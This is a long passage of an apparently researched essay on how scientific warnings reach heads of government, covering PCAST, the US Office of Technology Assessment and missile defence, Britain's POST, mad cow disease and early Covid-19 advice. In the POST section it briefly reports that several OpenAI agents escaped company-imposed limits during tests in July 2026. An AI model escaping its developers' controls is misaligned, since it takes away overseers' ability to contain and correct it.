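In May 2023, Biden's council formed a working group on the opportunities and risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, led by the physicist Laura Greene and the mathematician Terence Tao. The council also met Biden that year to discuss how AI was changing research. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* for 23 April 2024 record a session to approve *Supercharging Research*, a report mostly about using AI to speed up science. Biden had signed his main executive order on AI almost six months earlier, on 30 October 2023, so the formal report came too late to influence it, though the members may have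 done so in conversation.

### The council of 2026

Trump re-established PCAST by Executive Order 14177 on 23 January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) promised up to 24 members from industry, universities and government. Trump named the first 13 on 25 March 2026, 14 months after the order. Representative Valerie Foushee complained in a letter that the administration's review of its 2025 achievements in science and technology, published in the meantime, did not mention the council.

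Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, lists them:

- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google, whose companies build frontier AI models.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, whose companies design the chips that AI runs on.
- Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle and Michael Dell of Dell, which sell computing services and equipment.
- Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Fred Ehrsam, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.
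- Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard, who run nuclear energy companies, and David Friedberg, formerly of an agricultural technology company.
- John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who won a Nobel Prize in 2025.

Martinis is the only university researcher on the new council. Academics made up 19 of the 28 members of Biden's council and 7 of the 13 on Trump's first, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* (2026). Earlier presidents also appointed people from companies, but they usually chose heads of research over chief executives. The balance may still change, because Trump can name eleven more members. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported in 2019 that six of his first seven appointees that year also came from companies. Academics joined later.

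Kenny Evans, lead author on the PCAST study, told the magazine that the membership reflects the president's priorities, as it always has. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist, objected that the council had no biologist. The lack of one became more awkward in October 2026, when the White House's new AI task force asked PCAST for a report on AI risk that would cover biosecurity (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

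R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) found that all 13 advisors had a financial stake in AI. Nvidia, for example, took nearly 90 percent of its $216 billion in annual revenue from data centres and AI. PCAST members have long had conflicts of interest, and they routinely receive waivers on the ground that the government needs their expertise, but so many members sharing the same interest is new. A council drawn from universities and several industries can usually find a member with no stake in a question, but every member of this one had a stake in AI.

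The co-chairs are Kratsios, now OSTP director, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Kratsios has worked on AI policy in both Trump administrations. He became the government's chief technology officer in 2019, and in July 2025 he, Sacks and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, issued the AI Action Plan, which sought faster development and fewer regulations. In September 2026 Sacks suggested that fears of harm from AI were overblown, saying "I think this is becoming a panic" in an interview CBS News published as *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

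Weeks later Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his new AI czar (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Kratsios still has the legal duty to advise the president on technology, but another official now leads on AI, the most urgent technical question of the day.

### Closeness or independence

Many former advisers think closeness to the president matters most. Marburger and his co-chair at PCAST, Floyd Kvamme, told their successors that close ties to the administration had helped them find subjects it could use. Obama's adviser, John Holdren, said PCAST and the National Security Council were "joined at the hip". Evans and Matthews found that the council accomplished the most when the president took part.

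| President | Contact with PCAST | Reports and letters |
|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush | Held its first meeting at Camp David, met it periodically | 7 |
| Bill Clinton | Missed its first two meetings, met it rarely | 23 |
| George W. Bush | Semi-regular by some accounts, while critics called the council inactive | 18 |
| Barack Obama | Often attended its closed sessions | 36 |
| Donald Trump, first term | Never met it | 3 |

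These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the first Bush's council lasted about three years and Trump's less than two. Only Obama's council clearly stands out per year, with 4.5 reports and letters, and it had a bigger budget than the others. A long list of reports also does not show that they changed what a president did. Evans and Matthews say that nobody has yet properly traced which recommendations became policy, but they point to two clear successes under Obama: a report on hearing aids that led regulators to allow their sale without a prescription, and one on forensic evidence that courts now use.

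The case for independence is that close advisers can end up lending their names to decisions they opposed, as the scientists did in McNamara's speech. Evans and Matthews note that visible government control makes a council's advice less credible, and recommend an outside co-chair with the same authority as the science adviser. The same worry also applies to AI testing. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre were informally reporting to a White House office.

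Independence also has drawbacks. Primack and von Hippel show that scientists stopped the airliner by going to Congress and the public, but a president who expects his advisers to testify against him has less reason to consult them. Closeness to the president seems to matter more than independence for getting a warning to him. Independence matters more once he has heard the warning and rejected it, or when he needs to know whether the adviser has an interest in the answer.

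Garwin could oppose Nixon in public because he did not depend on the White House for a living. He worked for IBM, which did not build aircraft. The members of the 2026 council do not depend on the White House for a living either, and several are rich enough to tell any president what they think. But their outside careers and wealth are tied to AI, which gives them a reason to play down its dangers.

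## Science offices that serve legislatures

Congress stopped funding the supersonic airliner in 1971 without seeing the Garwin report, which the White House had kept confidential. The next year it created its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

An office like this depends on legislators to take its warnings further, by questioning ministers, withholding money, passing a law or pressing the subject until the head of government has to deal with it. A warning can stall at any of these steps. But the head of government does not employ the people who write the office's briefings, and cannot choose their subjects or suppress their findings.

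Members of Congress had wanted such an office for a decade before the 1972 Act created the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees judging a scientific programme too often relied on the scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that the executive agencies' expertise left Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned". The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes both men and the Act, which required the office to provide "early indications" of the good and bad effects of new technology.

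### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on the board that ran the US Office of Technology Assessment. They appointed its director for up to six years. Executive agencies had to give the office information on request, and the board could issue subpoenas. But the Act that created the office barred it from running laboratories, so unlike today's AI testing institutes, it relied on other people's measurements.

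According to *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), written by a consultant for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, each of the office's studies went through 15 stages. A small team of staff worked with a panel of 12 to 20 scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labour and consumers. The panel usually met three times. Outside experts wrote large parts of the text under contract, and as many as 100 other people might criticise the draft. The director then sent it to the board with a memo listing the main criticisms and the office's replies. A report ran to 200 or 300 pages, took one to two years and cost $500,000 on average. The office had a permanent staff of about 145 and completed 15 to 20 reports a year.

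The reports set out options without recommending any. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later argued that this suited Congress better than the National Academies' consensus recommendations, because many members want pros and cons rather than instructions. The office was therefore close to what Pielke calls an honest broker.

Formally, the office could begin a full study only if a committee chair, the board or the director asked for one. In practice, its staff suggested subjects to committees, which then requested the studies. A Senate aide complained to Warner that the office was always lobbying for work. But suggesting subjects was useful for warnings, because a specialist on the staff who saw a danger could look for a sympathetic committee. Members of the president's council, by contrast, need White House approval for their subjects.

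The office also published shorter background papers, which the board did not have to approve. The director could spend up to $30,000 on one without asking for permission.

### Star Wars and the Pentagon

On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced on television a research programme meant eventually to remove the threat of nuclear missiles. Officials named it the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), but it became widely known as Star Wars. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) expected Congress to ask about it and hired Ashton Carter, an MIT physicist who had worked for the office and later became defence secretary, in 2015. His paper cost $29,700. In November Senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, both members of the Foreign Relations Committee, asked the office to publish it in time for a hearing the following April.

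In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) concentrated on lasers and other weapons that would hit Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning, when they are easiest to see and still carry all their warheads. The American MX missile burned for about three minutes, but Pentagon studies had shown that a missile of the same size could burn out in less than one minute if it carried a quarter less weight. The Soviet Union could build such missiles, attack the American satellites, or send its warheads by bomber and cruise missile. Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote" that neither the public nor the government should count on it. He thought there was real dispute about the value of a less than perfect defence, and complained that the administration had not made clear whether it wanted a perfect defence or a lesser one.

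Pressler released the paper on 24 April 1984, thirteen months after Reagan's speech and one day before the hearing, where John Gibbons, the office's director, read long passages of it to the senators. The release was well timed, but politicians and commentators cited the paper as the office's official verdict, although the board had never reviewed it. Warner thought Gibbons had encouraged them by appearing to agree with the paper. Carter had also gone slightly beyond a technical finding by saying what should not guide national policy.

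On 4 June William Taft, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to Gibbons asking him to withdraw the paper. The Pentagon alleged "numerous errors" and "false conclusions", and experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory also criticised its physics. Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's objections to three outsiders: Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate in physics; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defence. All three praised the paper and advised him not to withdraw it. Gibbons reported this to the board on 13 July.

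Warner dismissed the three as unsympathetic to missile defence, but he gave evidence of this only for Townes. A better objection would have been that Carter thanks Kent in the introduction for help with the research. Still, the Pentagon could hardly call a retired general and one of its own former undersecretaries hostile outsiders, and their support probably did more for the paper than any physicist's.

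The two sides also argued over secrecy. Carter had seen classified work, and an Army official had warned him and his manager that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to other offices. According to Warner, Carter and his manager did not get clearance from those offices. Warner argued that the office had compromised national security, while Carter maintained that well-known physics was enough to explain the subject fully. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican on the office's board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate. Ted Stevens, another Republican on the board, had told Gibbons in March that by taking on such partisan subjects he might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office.

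In its spending law for 1986, Congress nevertheless ordered a further study, classified but with a public version, of whether missile defence could work and survive an attack. It specifically wanted to know about the software. The study's advisory panel included Richard Garwin, who had led Nixon's airliner review, and executives from the defence contractors Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas. Another member became the missile defence programme's chief scientist before the office published its report.

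The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress the classified version of its report *SDI* at the end of August 1987, but the public version did not appear until May 1988. In the preface, the office blamed the Defense Department for being slow to agree on what could be published. The missile defence programme's staff eventually helped to break the deadlock, but the department never agreed to release the last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat the system. The office published the report without them and protested that the refusal "stifles rational public debate".

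The office based its finding about software on experience with other large systems. The long-distance telephone network, for example, had become dependable only after years of use and repair. Missile defence software would be at least as complex, nobody could test it realistically, and it would probably be used in battle only once. The office concluded that there was "a significant probability (i.e., one large enough to take seriously)" that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance. Programme officials replied that they could test the software adequately, and that the military had deployed other systems, such as the Minuteman missile, without complete tests.

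On 24 April 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, summarising a Washington Post story, reported that the system "likely would" suffer such a failure. The office had described a probability large enough to take seriously, which may be one in five, whereas "likely" means more than one in two. Sherman Kent had found the same problem with "serious possibility" in 1951. This time the office had tried to define its phrase, but the definition was lost in the newspaper summary. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* rejected the finding but reported it more accurately.

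None of this made Reagan give up the programme. But in 1987 its officials told the office that neither they nor Reagan had ever aimed at a leakproof shield, and the first phase they planned was meant only to make Soviet planners less confident of the results of an attack. That was much nearer to what Carter had thought possible. It is hard to say how much of the change was due to the office, since Carter himself had described his main judgment as the consensus of informed specialists, and the Pentagon had many such specialists.

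### Why Congress closed the office

Critics complained from the 1970s onward that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that its reports too often came well after Congress had made its decisions. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University blamed the delays on thorough research and peer review, which could stretch a report to 18 months or more. The office's defenders answered that its staff also testified, held briefings and talked informally to committees while a report was under way.

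Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994 and set out to shrink the government, starting with Congress. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on the legislature's budget, praised the office's professionals but said other agencies did "very much the same thing". He named the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, and the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, replied that the auditors were not scientists and that the research service was already busy.

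Some Republicans tried to save part of the office. Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving it into the research service with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million instead of $22 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the merger would harm the service, and Congress did not approve it. The office closed on 29 September 1995, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*.

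The official reason for closing the Office of Technology Assessment was duplication, which is the least convincing explanation because no other body in Congress was producing technical studies of that depth. The complaint that its reports came late was fair, but most members who voted on the budget would not have cared much about it. Suspicion of bias probably mattered more. Democrats had controlled the House for the office's entire life, and in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms had accused it of being "obsessed" with proving Reagan wrong on missile defence. A 2004 article in The New Atlantis, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, gave perceived bias as the main reason Republicans opposed reviving the office.

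The missile defence papers show how hard it would have been to satisfy both complaints. Carter's paper reached the senators on time because it did not go through the panel and the board, but its opponents' best argument was that it had not been reviewed. The 1988 report went through every stage of review and came out five years after Reagan's speech.

Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the 1972 Act. Cutting the funding was easier than it would be for a president to abolish OSTP. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to reopen the office, but the final spending law left the money out. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* found lingering doubts among conservatives about the old model and its political baggage.

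### What the Government Accountability Office rebuilt

Congress's auditors took over part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 2001 Congress told the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to try one technology assessment, spend up to $500,000 on it, and report by June 2002. GAO studied the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, consulted 35 outside experts, and published its report in November 2002. By April 2020 it had produced 16 technology assessments, about as many as OTA finished in a year.

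Congress asked for more capacity in 2018, and in January 2019 GAO announced a new team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. GAO planned to increase the team from 49 specialists to as many as 140, roughly the size of the former Office of Technology Assessment. The team also audits federal science programmes and advises committees. It has no board of legislators from both parties to choose its subjects or defend it, and no specific statute covers its assessments, which GAO does under instructions in committee reports.

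The National Academy of Public Administration, which studied the question for Congress in 2019, was more worried about the people who receive such reports. Committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, leaving fewer people to read technical warnings, and the number of hearings fell by 63 percent between the 1979–80 and 2015–16 Congresses. The academy recommended a congressional science adviser to help committees hire specialists and to look for emerging problems, a task that no agency was clearly responsible for.

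### The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology

A group of British parliamentarians created the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) in 1989, after members had pressed for decades for more research help. Its current head describes how it works in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (Bennett, 2026). POST has 13 permanent staff. Its board includes members of both Houses, in proportion to their parties' strength, and experts nominated by the national academies. The board meets about four times a year to discuss which subjects to take on.

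POST's main product is a briefing of up to 3,600 words called a POSTnote. A doctoral student on a 13-week fellowship usually writes it under staff supervision, after reading the literature and interviewing up to 15 people. Colleagues elsewhere in Parliament check the draft for impartiality. Outside reviewers, including the government department concerned, then get ten working days to comment on its accuracy, balance and focus. POST gives no conclusions or recommendations of its own.

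| | OTA in 1984 | POST in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | About 145 | 13 |
| Main product | Report of 200 to 300 pages | Briefing of up to 3,600 words |
| Time to produce | One to two years | Three to six months |
| Output a year | 15 to 20 | About 30 |
| Who drafts it | Staff and paid contractors | Mostly doctoral students |

A POSTnote is far quicker and cheaper to produce than an OTA report, but much less thorough. POST collects what outside experts already know, and it would struggle to contradict a defence ministry on the ministry's own programme, as OTA did in 1984. POST has never faced a campaign like the one against OTA, perhaps because its work gives governments little to object to.

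POST runs a horizon scan for problems further off. In 2024 it consulted hundreds of experts about issues that might face Parliament in the next five years, and used an AI tool to sort their answers. Academics also work inside Parliament for longer periods, including a research lead on AI who spends three days a week there. Bennett concedes that POST cannot foresee or cover every subject that deserves a briefing, and says it is trying shorter papers written with outside experts.

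POST has regularly covered AI. It published *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* in December 2025. On 8 June 2026 it published a short briefing on AI for cyber resilience, and on 16 July another on software that guesses a person's age from a photograph. The two short briefings were the only ones mainly about AI among the 15 that POST listed between 11 May and 16 July, and neither was about whether developers could keep control of their most capable models.

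Members use POST's work. From January to July 2025, debates, committee reports and library briefings cited POST 54 times, counting each document once, and three members cited it in a single debate on generative AI in schools that July. Government papers have also cited it. Bennett does not claim that a briefing has changed a prime minister's mind, and citations could not show this, because members quote research to support a case they already hold as well as to form one.

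### From a briefing to a question for the prime minister

Select committees are the most important readers of POST's briefings. They are cross-party groups of members who examine a department or a broad subject, and the office primarily supports them, according to its *Editorial policy*. Committee staff use the briefings to choose subjects for inquiries and define technical terms, and they ask POST in confidence about possible witnesses. The committee then questions ministers, company executives and scientists in public and publishes recommendations. The government must reply to these, normally within two months.

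A POSTnote, an inquiry and a government reply can easily take a year in total, so a committee in a hurry writes a letter. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits the company had placed on them during tests. On 4 September the Commons science committee wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the new AI minister, who attends Cabinet, asking for an update on this and other matters. The letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), describes the escape as "widely reported". The committee was writing at least five weeks after the escape and apparently had no better source than the news, although the government's own testers were well placed to understand what had happened.

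The chairs of the select committees also sit on the Liaison Committee, which has questioned the prime minister in public since 2002, usually two or three times a year. There, a chair who has spent months on a subject can ask several questions in a row and notice when an answer misses the point, whereas exchanges at the prime minister's weekly questions in the Commons are short and mostly partisan.

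The committee usually announces its broad themes in advance, so officials have to brief the prime minister on them, which may be the most useful part of the process. A warning that has sat in a department for months has to go into the prime minister's folder, because officials do not want the prime minister to hear of it first from a committee chair on live television. The prime minister's reply is also on the record, so the chairs can return to it at the next session.

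The committee cannot do this quickly. If a danger appears just after one session, the next may be four months or more away, and it will also have to cover the economy, the health service and current wars. The chairs rely on public information, so they can't ask about a risk that the government and the companies have kept secret. They also can't compel the prime minister to attend. Boris Johnson took office in July 2019 and first appeared in May 2020. The session of 30 November 2026 fell in the same month as the AI Security Institute's letter to the prime minister, an unusually short interval.

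Congress has no equivalent. Presidents almost never testify, although Gerald Ford did in 1974 to explain why he had pardoned Nixon. Members who want a president to respond to a technical warning have to question subordinates, cut a budget or go to the newspapers, as they did over the airliner and missile defence.

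## Mad cow disease: how a caveat was lost, 1986 to 1996

Members of Parliament who question a minister about a technical danger depend on the minister's account of what the scientists found. In 1989 British ministers gave Parliament a prompt, detailed and mostly accurate account of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal illness that leaves a cow's brain full of tiny holes. But they softened the scientists' most important caveat, and within about a year ministers and their officials had stopped mentioning it.

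### From the laboratory to ministers

Vets at the Central Veterinary Laboratory identified mad cow disease in November 1986. The laboratory belonged to the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, which was responsible for both the prosperity of farming and the safety of food. For the first half of 1987 the ministry restricted what its vets could tell outsiders about the disease, partly out of concern for exports. Its chief vet told ministers about it in June 1987, about seven months after the diagnosis.

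By the end of 1987 John Wilesmith, the laboratory's head of epidemiology, had concluded that cattle were catching BSE from meat and bone meal, a protein feed made from animal remains. The ministry waited until March 1988 to consult the government's chief medical officer, and its ban on giving such feed to cattle and sheep took effect on 18 July 1988, more than six months after Wilesmith reached his conclusion. Even so, ministers later told Parliament that they had imposed the ban "immediately" after learning the probable source.

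Margaret Thatcher's agriculture minister could ban a feed without her, so nobody had to take the news to her the way Sachs had taken the news about uranium to Roosevelt. The seven months are therefore the time the news took to reach departmental ministers. Thatcher must have known of the danger by February 1989, when her government published the scientists' report.

### The Southwood working party

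Sir Donald Acheson, the chief medical officer, feared "potentially a very serious problem" and asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to chair a small working party. Southwood later testified that he had walked into a turf war between the health and agriculture departments, and that agriculture ministry staff had a "marked tendency to be optimistic", according to Times Higher Education's *'Too secret...too late'*. He also recalled Sir Derek Andrews, the ministry's top official, saying he hoped the group's recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews disputed this, writing to the official inquiry that there was no record of any such remark, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998).

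Soon after its first meeting in June 1988, the group advised the government to slaughter cattle suspected of having BSE and to keep their carcasses out of food. Ministers received the final report on 9 February 1989 and published it 18 days later.

Southwood and his three colleagues had almost no direct evidence on whether people could catch BSE. The most similar known human disease, Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), can take decades to appear after infection. The group reasoned instead from scrapie, a similar brain disease of sheep. British sheep had had scrapie for more than 200 years, and nobody had found any sign that eating them harmed people. If cattle had caught scrapie through their feed, BSE was probably harmless to people too. But an infection that passes into a new species may become able to infect others, and the official inquiry later doubted that BSE had come from ordinary scrapie.

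The scientists knew they were arguing from analogy. They said the risk of transmission to humans appeared remote, but added that if they were wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

A decision about precautions needs both statements. The group put no number on "remote", but suppose it meant one chance in fifty. BSE had cost taxpayers more than £5 billion by 2000, according to The Telegraph. Nobody could have foreseen that figure in 1989, but one chance in fifty of losing £5 billion is an expected loss of £100 million, before counting any deaths. By comparison, the government expected to spend almost £1 million on BSE research in 1988–89. Without the second statement, a reader can't estimate the expected loss and can take "remote" to mean that there is no need to worry.

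The report also failed to point out that infected cattle that looked healthy were still entering the food supply. Farmers were sending suspected cases for destruction, but BSE takes about five years to produce symptoms and most beef cattle die younger than that. Farmers Weekly's *BSE* (2000) noted that the official inquiry criticised the working party for this omission. The group did suggest that manufacturers keep cattle thymus and offal, including brain and spinal cord, out of baby food, but it saw no need to label products for older children and adults that contained brain or spleen. Acheson advised mothers not to give these tissues to infants under about 18 months.

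### From "extremely serious" to "safe"

On the day of publication Lord Fanshawe asked in the House of Lords what the working party had concluded. Baroness Trumpington, a junior agriculture minister, replied for the government, and her full answer is in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. She passed on the caveat, but said the implications of a mistake would be "serious" rather than "extremely serious". Later in her answer, a risk that "appears remote" became one that "is very remote". She used "extreme" only for the government's own precautions, which she called a matter of "extreme prudence". John MacGregor, the agriculture minister, gave the Commons the same softened caveat, printed in Hansard (1989) for 10 March.

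An official could have made any one of these changes without meaning to mislead. But they all made BSE sound less worrying, and readers of the parliamentary answer had no reason to suspect that the original was stronger.

Trumpington also told the Lords that there was no evidence of any link between BSE and CJD. This was true but weak reassurance, because vets had identified BSE little more than two years earlier. Even if people had already caught it, few or none would yet have been ill. The most useful response to the caveat came from the government, which promised to watch for changes in the pattern of CJD and set up a surveillance unit in Edinburgh in 1990.

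Ministers also acted more cautiously than they spoke. In June 1989 MacGregor announced a ban on brain, spinal cord and certain other cattle offal in all human food, which took effect that November. The ban went further than Southwood's group had recommended. The official inquiry approved of it but criticised the way it was presented, which played down its importance in protecting human health.

In May 1990 vets diagnosed a similar brain disease in a pet cat, which suggested that BSE might have crossed to another species through food. Beef sales fell. Acheson said that everyone could eat British beef safely, and John Gummer, MacGregor's successor, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. These assurances left out the warning from the government's own scientists that the consequences would be extremely serious if their assessment was wrong.

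Acheson's statement was defensible, because if slaughterhouses removed the dangerous organs, the rest of the carcass was probably safe. But after repeated reassurances, slaughterhouse workers and meat inspectors had little reason to think a scrap of spinal cord mattered. In 1995 government vets found pieces of spinal cord attached to carcasses that inspectors had passed as fit to eat.

### The announcement of March 1996

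By March 1996 the Edinburgh unit had found ten people, all unusually young for CJD, with a form of the disease that nobody had described before. It told the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee, the government's expert group on BSE, on 8 March. On 20 March Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, told the Commons that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban of 1989.

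Twelve days was fast compared with the seven months of 1987. By the time John Major, now prime minister, discussed the news with his Cabinet that morning, the Daily Mirror had already printed it. The government had no plan for a finding that its own scientists had called possible seven years earlier. It promptly accepted the expert committee's advice to debone beef from cattle over 30 months old. Within two weeks, under pressure from shops and farmers, it banned the sale of meat from these cattle. By then the European Union had banned all British beef exports.

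### What the Phillips Inquiry found

Tony Blair's government appointed a senior judge, Lord Phillips, to investigate. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives (2024), he obtained a six-month extension before the hearings opened in March 1998. He published his report in 16 volumes on 26 October 2000. One volume is about the Southwood working party, and all the others refer to it.

Phillips and his colleagues concluded that ministers and officials had not lied. Most sincerely believed the risk was remote, but "they did not trust the public to adopt as sanguine an attitude", in words quoted by The Independent. Phillips described their approach as one "whose object was sedation". Ministers and officials feared that journalists and dissident scientists would seize on each new finding and set off a food scare or, worse, a vaccine scare.

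The worry about vaccines was understandable. Manufacturers used material from cattle to make some of them, and if frightened parents had refused vaccination, children would have died of preventable diseases. That was a good reason to choose words carefully, but it hardly justified telling people that beef was safe without telling them what the judgement depended on. Phillips thought the campaign of reassurance was a mistake, because the public felt betrayed in March 1996 and believed the government less afterwards.

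Secrecy had also delayed the response. Phillips found that vets outside the ministry would probably have recognised and reported cases sooner if the ministry had not restricted information in early 1987. In *'Too secret...too late'*, Southwood accused the ministry of excessive secrecy, starting late, keeping research in-house and reading scientific advice too optimistically. He was not neutral, since Phillips had criticised his working party too, but the wording of the 1989 statements supports his point about the scientific advice.

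Phillips objected that ministers and officials went on citing the Southwood report for years as a settled scientific verdict, when it was a provisional opinion from early 1989, and treated it as proof that no further precautions were necessary. How much to spend on guarding against a remote disaster is a political question, but Southwood's group had partly answered it for them by advising against special labels. If Southwood remembered correctly, Andrews had let him know which answer the ministry would prefer. Ministers could then cite the scientists' advice instead of defending the choice themselves. The government again treated a political question as a scientific one in March 1996, when it looked to its expert committee to decide what should happen to older cattle.

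Departments also failed to talk to each other. In the Commons debate on the inquiry's findings (Hansard, 2001), one speaker pointed out that Phillips had rejected two former Cabinet ministers' evidence on communication between departments and on contingency planning.

Phillips nevertheless judged that most of those responsible for dealing with BSE emerged with credit, and said that anyone hoping for "villains or scapegoats" should go away disappointed. He asked readers to see his criticisms in context, since the people who had done the most about BSE were also the most likely to have made mistakes. Hours after publication, John Major called the report "impressive and objective" (Major (2000), in *Mr Major’s Commons Speech on the BSE Enquiry*).

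About 80 people had died of the new form of CJD when Phillips reported, and the British total has since reached 178. It is hard to say how many of these deaths resulted from the lost caveat. If most victims ate infected food before the offal ban, as the expert committee thought in 1996, clearer warnings after February 1989 could have saved only people infected in the months before the ban took effect, or later because slaughterhouses were careless. Southwood wrote that nobody may ever know whether lax enforcement after 1989 caused a single death. The damage to public trust is much easier to trace to the lost caveat.

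### New rules for scientific advice

The first reform came in March 1997, before Phillips had begun work, when Robert May, the government's chief scientific adviser, issued guidelines to departments. He told them to look for emerging problems early, consult a wide range of experts inside and outside government, publish the advice they received and be open about uncertainty. Under these rules anyone could have checked a bad summary of Southwood's findings against the original, but publication is a limited safeguard. The government published the Southwood report on the same day as Trumpington's answer, and the softened version still prevailed.

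Ministers answered all 167 of Phillips's recommendations. In 2000 the government gave food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, which had no duty to promote farming and could publish its advice to ministers. In 2001 it abolished the agriculture ministry and merged its work into a new environment department. Under a code of practice issued the same year, scientific advisory committees were to explain how certain they were and record serious disagreements. Departments also began to appoint their own chief scientific advisers, starting with the larger users of science, until almost every department had one. These advisers were to challenge evidence within their departments and warn the government's chief scientific adviser of problems that, like BSE, crossed departmental lines.

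There is little evidence that these reforms worked. The guidelines and the code are not laws, and nobody can test how the BSE crisis would have gone with them in place. The best example in their favour comes from the early 2000s, when scientists worried that some sheep had eaten the same contaminated feed and that any BSE in them might be mistaken for scrapie. The Food Standards Agency told the public about this theoretical risk, explained that nobody had found BSE in British flocks, and did not advise people to stop eating lamb, and no scare like that of 1996 followed.

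The chief scientific adviser also gained influence with the prime minister. About a month into the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, David King, May's successor, brought together epidemiologists whose models suggested that the government was slaughtering infected herds too slowly. He took their findings to Blair, who ordered faster and wider slaughter. The epidemic declined, but many vets still argue that it had already begun to do so and that the wider cull killed healthy animals unnecessarily. King's access got the warning to Blair quickly but did not settle whether the models were right. SAGE later did this work, including during Covid-19.

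The rules gave less protection to advisers who disagreed with ministers in public. In October 2009 the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt, who chaired the government's advisory council on drugs, after Nutt argued in a lecture that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs. Johnson said that Nutt had crossed the line from advice into campaigning against government policy. Other scientists resigned from the council in protest, and in 2010 the government issued principles promising advisers academic freedom. Departmental advisers also had uneven access to the people they advised. In 2012 a House of Lords committee was still asking for each of them to have a seat on the department's board and direct access to its ministers.

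## Covid-19 in London and Washington, January to March 2020

After mad cow disease, British officials rewrote their rules so that scientists' warnings would reach ministers with the uncertainty left in. Covid-19 was the hardest test of those rules. The British and American responses can be compared unusually closely because Boris Johnson and Donald Trump faced the same virus in the same weeks, had much the same facts from China and the World Health Organization (WHO), and told their citizens to avoid contact with other people on the same day, 16 March 2020.

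Mad cow disease also affected how Johnson reacted to the news. Early in January his health secretary, Matt Hancock, told him in the lobby of the House of Commons that he was worried about "this Chinese virus". Johnson saw no reason to panic. In *Written Statement of Boris Johnson* (2023), he recalled that he had written about mad cow disease in the 1990s and remembered a medical officer predicting so many human victims that the country would need hospices on every corner. In the end few people caught it. As mayor of London he had also seen a bird flu scare come to nothing. He now calls his reasoning from these earlier scares "fallacious".

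### How a warning reaches the prime minister

In a health emergency, two officials bring scientific warnings to the prime minister. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser has the same rank as a department's top civil servant and reports to the Cabinet Secretary. Patrick Vallance, a clinical academic, held the post from 2018 to 2023. The chief medical officer for England, Chris Whitty, is an epidemiologist and the government's principal medical adviser. The two spoke several times a day during the pandemic.

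The Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) and the Chief Medical Officer jointly chaired SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which has no permanent members. The chairs invite scientists to each meeting according to the questions at hand. Most of the scientists are unpaid, and government officials attend as observers. Subgroups do much of the detailed work. The modelling subgroup, SPI-M, compares results from teams at several universities. NERVTAG, a separate health department committee, assesses new respiratory viruses. The GCSA's staff write up each SAGE meeting as a consensus statement, which the chairs approve and circulate around government.

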